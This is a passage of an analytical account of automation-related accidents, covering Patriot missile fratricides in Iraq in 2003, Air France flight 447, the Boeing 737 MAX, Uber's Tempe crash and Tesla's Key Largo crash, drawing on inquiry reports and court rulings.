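The ministry says the crew launched the missile themselves. Kahn and colleagues likewise report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of those incidents, requiring human approval did not prevent it, because the person approving had no information that the computer lacked.

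### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March the pilot of a US F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted him. According to NBC News, the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The public summary of the Defense Science Board's classified report (2005) counts the incident as a third case of fratricide and attributes it to the pilot's belief that the battery was an enemy missile site. CBS News, by contrast, counted three occasions when Patriot itself had failed to tell friend from enemy. Neither account describes what the pilot saw on his instruments, so it is hard to say how much of the error was his.

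Other pilots were worried about Patriot. In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, named avoiding its missiles as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his carrier.

By then commanders had added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, they told the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode and track threats, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give a person time for a second look. The effect of a launcher's status now depended on the engagement mode:

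| Engagement mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then created a false track on the radar, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," so that they would be prepared if he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

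The standby rule thus created a new way to fail. With the launchers on standby, an operator who doubted a track no longer had to stop the system to prevent a shot. But the order to bring the launchers to ready, which sounded like preparation, had become an order to fire. The director gave this order at the battalion, while the setting that determined whether it would cause a launch was at the batteries. The rule may still have prevented other mistaken shots in the meantime, but neither Hawley nor the Board gives a count.

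Accounts differ on what the soldiers had seen. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley also wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the jet, but in his 2017 account the track did not come from the jet. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which steers with its own seeker in the last stage of flight. The seeker detected no ballistic missile where the radar had shown one, but it did detect the F/A-18.

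If the later account is right, better identification of aircraft would not have prevented the launch, because there was nothing where the battery fired. A second battery's report was not necessarily good confirmation either, since the same interference may have affected both radars.

### Two errors in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft. Two out of 11 is 18%, the rate that prompted the Army to ask for his study. The wide 95% interval around that rate comes from the binomial distribution. Let *p* be the chance that an engagement is against a friendly aircraft, and suppose that the engagements are independent. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which two or more such errors would have only a 2.5% chance:

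1 − (1 − *p*)¹¹ − 11*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹¹ + 11*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 55*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025

The solutions are 2.3% and 51.8%. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because commanders changed the firing procedure between the first error and the second.

The Defense Science Board used a very different denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties (0.005%). The same method gives an interval from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. With some 60 batteries in the region, including allied ones, the Board estimated that Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so it concluded that even a very small chance of failure could produce fratricide.

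A pilot's risk of being shot down by Patriot on a flight was about 0.005%. For a crew with a missile on the display, the 18% is a better guide to the chance that the target is a friendly aircraft, but it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two errors, the rate would have been about 2%.

The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though the exact figures give about 4,600 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in about 4,600 for a missile would give as many false alarms as real ones. The Army had trained its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real. In Iraq, crews had much more reason to doubt an alarm, even if the software was no less accurate than before.

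Both rates leave out wrong classifications that disappeared, or that a crew rejected, before anyone fired, so the software's own error rate per flight was probably higher than one in 20,500.

### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the incidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another analysis of the incidents themselves, since the official boards had done that. Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train.

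Hawley's explanation starts with the design. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually automated Patriot and left operators the tasks the software could not handle. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. As a result, the operators' job had changed from controlling engagements to supervising a computer, but the Army kept training and assigning people for the old job.

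A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The developers looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, but did not fully solve the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Everyone assumed that the operators would catch the remaining errors, but according to Hawley, nobody ever tested this assumption.

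The training would not have prepared them to do so. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until it went smoothly, and the Army judged them by how well they performed it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery's van and at the battalion. The crews worked in a culture that valued speed and trust in the system, and in Hawley's view they did what the Army had taught them.

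He also criticizes his own profession, human factors. The Army's specialists in the field had reviewed Patriot for some 20 years, but they mostly examined its controls and displays and gave users questionnaires, as if operators still ran the system by hand. When tests showed that people were struggling, officials often classed the problem as a training issue to fix later, and mostly never fixed it. None of the Patriot reviews mentioned the *Vincennes* or Three Mile Island, although specialists had discussed both cases widely.

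This account explains well why a crew would accept a wrong classification, but less well why these particular crews faced one. The whole Patriot force shared the drills, staffing practices and culture, but only two engagements went wrong. The causes specific to the Tornado engagement were a dead transponder, a descent that matched the missile criteria and missing communications equipment. Hawley accepts something like this limit when he writes that his field can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

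The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about crews, but listed a technical fault first. Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it. It also found that the Patriot, Navy and airborne radar systems exchanged much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its third finding was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

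### Who was to blame

Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, finding no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder.

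The RAF's board of inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules part of the cause. It listed eight contributory factors. The transponder was one, and five concerned Patriot: its missile criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The transponder was not solely to blame, because Patriot could not safely treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Transponders break often enough that the coalition had a procedure for aircraft that lost theirs, but it worked only if the pilot knew about the failure.

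The investigators were less lenient about the F/A-18 shootdown. Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures for bringing a launcher to launch status, though it did not explain how in its public summary. An Army board held that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch, and recommended a general officer's reprimand because he had not done so.

Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning obvious hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The director also had very little time to realise that an unintended launch had happened, conclude that the track was false and get an abort order through. NBC News reported that, according to White's father, the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch.

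A stronger argument against him is that he gave the order at all. If he had been told that the batteries were in automatic mode and forgot, giving the order was an understandable operator error. If nobody had told him, he could not have known what the order would do, and whoever set up the standby procedure made the error. Hawley leaves both possibilities open. Either way, it was a design error that an order to make the batteries ready caused them to fire.

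The F/A-18 shootdown also supports an argument by the research organisation CNA (2018), based on its analyses of past military operations, that human control over the final decision to fire is too narrow a protection. The launcher had already fired before anyone at the battalion thought about whether to fire.

### What the Army changed

The fastest and bluntest response came from the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that. The restriction largely removed the risk to friendly aircraft, but in practice it also took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. The restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

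The inquiries recommended slower and more precise remedies. The RAF's board and its reviewing commander asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improve data exchange between air-defence systems, and give operators more control over Patriot's engagements. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included events they hadn't been briefed on. Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews.

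The Army tested some of these ideas in 2006. It gave a Patriot unit new software and a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Officials had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. Hawley's team watched the preparations and found that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Those who requested the software's release nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

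The crew was badly trained, so the test was not a fair trial of the new command post. It did show that the remedies depended on each other. The software and the command post gave operators more to decide, which made expertise more important, but the Army had not given them that expertise.

Hawley reported some progress by 2017. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he considers perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions, and trainees practised cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

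Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Crews who trusted the system too little could then lose the battle. Deciding when to switch modes is hardest in the kind of war that the Board expected next, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at once. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system. But real missile attacks are rare, so most of that experience has to come from exercises, and he doubts that simulators can fully prepare people for extreme situations.

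### The Army and the Navy

The Navy relied more on its crews than the Army did, and staffed Aegis accordingly. According to Kahn and colleagues, several trained sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned crews in its training documents that parts of Aegis were prone to fail. The Army began teaching similar warnings only after 2003.

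Kahn and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two organisations rather than to the machines, but the machines they compare also differ in design. An Aegis crew can separately switch on rules that query transponders, identify tracks or remove false ones such as weather clutter, while Patriot combines identification in a single automatic mode. Aegis operators can therefore automate one step and do another themselves, the kind of control Hawley found missing in Patriot. A cruiser also has room for many more people than a Patriot van. Because of these differences, the Army could not have copied the Navy's practice just by telling its crews to be more suspicious.

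The Navy's approach did not prevent the shootdowns by the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* either, and no available count of engagements allows a comparison of the two services' error rates. The services' instructions for the problem that destroyed the Tornado were also closer than the contrast suggests. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy.

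## Air France 447, 2009: an autopilot that handed over to pilots untrained for the situation

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had switched off because it had lost reliable data, and two pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand in conditions they had never practised. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second.

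### From blocked sensors to a stall

An airliner measures its speed with *Pitot probes*, small tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three heated probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the flight control computers discard it. This protects against one faulty probe, but not against ice crystals in a cloud blocking several at once. On Flight 447, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could melt them.

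The probes exceeded the certification standards, but according to the BEA, most such failures in cruise had happened outside the conditions those standards covered. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model, and the first aircraft got its new probes two days before the accident.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, and the automatic thrust control followed within seconds. The flight controls also switched from *normal law* to *alternate law*. In normal law, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law they can only warn of one. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep.

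The captain had left for his rest eight minutes earlier. The less experienced of the two copilots, aged 32, took the controls. He struggled to keep the wings level and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that altitude only by losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and his colleague went back to looking for the fault.

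The pilot's stick inputs were unnecessary. The BEA describes a simulation in which an A330 rolled gradually to the left when its pilot did not touch the stick, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. On Flight 447, the left speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, and the right one after at most 61 seconds.

Investigators could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The blocked probes had also made his altitude reading drop by about 300 feet, which he may have tried to correct. For some time he had wanted to climb out of the cloud. He may also have feared flying too fast, since a message on the central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it.

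The *flight director*, a pair of bars that a pilot follows to stay on the intended path, may also have misled him. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed but reappeared by themselves several times, sometimes indicating nose-up. If he followed them, he made what research on automation bias calls an error of commission. The BEA thinks he probably did follow them, but it had to recalculate their positions because the recorder did not store them.

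### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound. The pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose.

| Time since disconnection | Altitude | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 seconds | 37,500 feet, climbing | about 6° | starts |
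| About 1 minute | 38,000 feet, the highest point | 16° | sounding |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute | over 40° | stops |
| From then until impact at 4 minutes 23 seconds | falling | at least 35° whenever valid | returns ten times |

The stall warning stopped because the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so this rule prevents false alarms, and an airliner normally cannot fly nearly that slowly. But in the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he apparently responded by pulling up again, which silenced it.

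This was a serious design error, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The warning began while there was still time to recover and had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot had mentioned it. The BEA considers that it was probably too late to regain control by the time the warning stopped. The silence did more harm to the captain's chances of understanding what was happening, because he had returned to the cockpit only seconds before.

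The crew had some reason to distrust the stall warning. It had sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. The blocked probes had cut it short then too, because the software uses the measured speed to set the angle at which the warning starts. Another alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. No light or symbol specific to a stall accompanied the spoken warning, and the BEA cites experiments in which people under a heavy workload favoured what they saw over what they heard.

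### What the pilots had practised

Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed readings required pilots to switch off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors, then set a known thrust and a known pitch, about 5 degrees nose-up at high altitude. Both copilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous year, but at low altitude, in a scenario they knew about beforehand, and with speed readings that disagreed without setting off any alarms. On flight 447 they recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure.

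Their stall training had the same limits. They had practised at around 10,000 feet, expecting the stall warning and with their response prepared. In high-altitude cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, and neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at that altitude. The copilots faced a distribution shift between training and flight, similar to the gap Hawley found between the Patriot crews' drills and the war in Iraq.

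Routine flights gave them little more practice. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. On long-haul flights, the autopilot does most of the flying between take-off and landing. An internal Air France review, which the BEA quotes, had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

Yet other crews had coped with the same failure. The BEA studied 13 earlier losses of reliable speed readings in cruise on A330s and closely related A340s. All the aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, and apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The pilots had concentrated on holding a steady attitude or had descended. The investigators did not find that any of the crews had applied the procedure for unreliable speed.

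Before the accident, Air France, Airbus and the regulators considered the risk under control because of such recoveries. A procedure existed, and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. But 13 recoveries in 13 events are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The recoveries also weren't evidence that the procedure worked, since crews were recovering without it. A Brazilian A330 had come closer to an accident in 2003, when both pilots pulled up after the probes iced over. They triggered several stall warnings, but pushed the nose down hard each time.

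### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who must watch for failures and take over in abnormal conditions, when control is hardest. But skills fade without use, and automation removes the routine work that would maintain them. An operator who takes over may therefore have less skill than a manual operator, even though the task may require more.

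Bainbridge added that this problem may go unnoticed under an automated plant's first supervisors, because they learned their skills by running it manually, an experience their successors will not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Flight 447 fits much of this argument. The computers could not control the aircraft without reliable airspeed readings, so they handed control to the pilots, who had almost no experience of that situation. The crew also included both generations in the argument. Both copilots had flown the highly automated A320 as their first airliner, whereas the captain had earlier flown the Caravelle, a jet designed in the 1950s. He did not recognise the stall either, but he returned to the cockpit after it had begun, so his failure is weak evidence of whether older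 skills would have helped at the start.

The argument fits less well on manual skill, because the physical task was easy. Leaving the stick almost alone would have kept the aircraft near its altitude. The pilots mainly failed to understand what was happening. They had also never been taught to fly by hand at high altitude, so it is misleading to say that they had lost the skill. More routine hand flying at low altitude might have given them a lighter touch, but it would not have shown them how small the margins are in cruise.

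In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments mostly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures, which is close to what went wrong on flight 447.

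Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach in *Flying the Needles* (2016) and found more decay. Long-haul pilots flew the approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This supports Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't use. However, neither experiment tested a sudden failure at high altitude, and the other included only sixteen pilots.

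The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the A330's pilots could not see directly. With the display, pilots would have less to work out under stress. The investigators acknowledged that exercises have a limit, because a pilot who knows a failure is coming will be less startled by it.

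### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that kept acting

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on wrong data, unlike the software on flight 447, which disconnected when its data disagreed. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both accidents that sensor read far above the true angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The A330's pilots had to take over flying from the autopilot, whereas the 737's pilots had to identify what was pushing the nose down and stop it. Before the first crash, their manuals did not describe MCAS.

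Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category well below catastrophic. The BEA reports the same rating for a loss of airspeed readings on the A330. Both ratings depended on the crew responding correctly. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter the movement with the switches on their control columns and cut power to the tail's motor if it continued.

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested this assumption too narrowly. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. A faulty sensor can also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider how pilots respond to all of these together. The Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash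 (2019) found that the assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong, and that it had helped make relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

As with the A330, one crew had recovered from the same fault. The evening before the Lion Air crash, other pilots flying the same aircraft cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Their written report left out the stall warning and how they had stopped the tail's movement, so the next crew did not learn of either. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and MCAS acted again after the power came back on. The NTSB accepted Ethiopia's findings about MCAS but objected that the Ethiopian investigation had not looked closely enough at the crew's performance.

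### The verdict of 2026

French courts have disagreed about how far an employer or manufacturer is to blame when a crew does not respond as expected. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over flight 447. It found that they had made mistakes but that these had not been proven to cause the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and its presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain behind the pilots' actions.

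According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France was accused of failing to train pilots for iced probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines and ensure they provided that training. Both companies said they would appeal.

The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings. The pilot's first sharp pull may have been a reflex, but he and his colleague had altimeters that showed the climb, and the colleague read them correctly. Continuing to pull was an operator error, even judged by what they could know at the time. The 13 earlier recoveries show that pilots could avoid this error. They do not show that the companies were blameless, because those crews had not followed the procedure the companies relied on either.

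## Supervised self-driving cars: the crashes at Tempe, 2018, and Key Largo, 2019

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The operator heard a warning a fifth of a second before the impact, whereas the pilots of flight 447 had more than four minutes between losing their autopilot and crashing.

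The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's sensor data and video of the operator.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

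Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it assumed they would stay where they were. Both rules mattered at Tempe because the software kept reclassifying a woman walking beside a bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Operator |
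|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | looking down |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | looking down |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary | looking down |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | looking down |
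| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left | looking down |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | looking down |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | hears the alert, then steers at 0.02 seconds |

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. It could recognise pedestrians anywhere, but it never assigned the goal of crossing the road to those who were away from a crossing. It could still predict that they would cross by measuring their movement, provided it classed them as pedestrians for long enough. This account, based on a later passage in the NTSB's report, fits the design better than an earlier passage, which attributes the failure to class Herzberg as a pedestrian to her being away from a crossing.

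The discarded positions would have been useful for predicting Herzberg's path. By a rough calculation from the lane widths in the report, she walked about 3 metres in the first 1.7 seconds, which brought her to the edge of the lane beside the car's. At that pace, she would reach the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the lidar detected her partly in it. A straight-line forecast made 3.9 seconds before the impact would therefore have predicted the danger while the car was still 74 metres away.

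Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crossings. Its operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Its test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's engineers made a design error when they left this known hazard out of the software's predictions and relied on the operator to deal with it. The crash is therefore a poor example of a failure caused by unforeseen conditions.

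### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that a bicycle would be in the car's path and could no longer steer around it. By then, avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software could apply.

Uber had limited the braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity (*g*). It also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If a situation required more than these limits allowed, the software held back its braking for one second. During this *action suppression*, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms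 could make the car swerve or brake violently.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as it could only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard could have made the collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered more than the pause, though the pause has attracted much attention. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the software had started braking immediately, within its two limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. The brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

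The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

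Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, got a similar result on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber and Volvo fixed the radar and braking conflicts after the crash, so these problems were solvable.

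### The operator, alone with a phone

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it streamed a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input.

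Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the sensors detected her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, even after allowing for drivers' tendency not to look outside their lane in a bend. Vasquez's inattention was an operator error, because she knew that her job was to watch the road and that Uber banned phone use.

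Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to do the job properly, and no longer had a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or noticed the television show.

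Uber could have discovered the problem from its own recordings. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes before the crash. But managers rarely reviewed the videos unless somebody reported a possible offence, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these infrequent reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which gave Uber good reason to check more often. Uber retrained nine of the operators and dismissed the other nine.

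### The NTSB's order of causes, and the prosecutors'

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor safety culture led to three contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

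The NTSB does not assign blame, so this order is not a ranking of it. The findings include the software's inability to predict Herzberg's path, but the statement of probable cause covers it only under Uber's inadequate risk assessment. The NTSB reasoned that anyone testing unfinished software should expect it to fail, so the safety of the test depends on the protections around it. By that reasoning, though, the NTSB should have given more prominence to Uber's decisions to remove two of those protections, the factory braking and the second operator.

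In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A criminal case against an individual can rest on one person's conduct, whereas Uber's part in the crash consisted of several decisions by different people, each made for a technical or commercial reason.

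### Key Largo: a finished product, used by its owner

Vasquez was an employee testing an unfinished system on a mapped route, whereas George McGee was driving home in his own Tesla Model S on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot engaged. At the time, Autopilot could steer within a lane and keep a set distance from traffic ahead, but it did not stop for stop signs, and the driver had to watch the road throughout.

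McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the crash site as a T-junction on a two-lane county road in Key Largo, Florida. The car passed a stop sign and, according to Electrek, a flashing red light, at about 62 mph. It went through the junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

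Uber's operators could start its software only on routes the company had mapped. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this county road, even though Tesla had written in the manual that the steering function was intended for motorways and similar limited-access roads. Tesla left McGee to enforce that limit, although it could have written software to do so.

Tesla said after the trial that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. This is Tesla's best argument, since it would mean that Autopilot was steering but could not brake. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had led drivers like McGee to expect too much from the car. On this view, Tesla was partly responsible for his mistaken trust, even if the software worked as designed.

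In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports compensatory damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages between them. Tesla's total was large despite its smaller share of the fault because over four-fifths of it was punitive.

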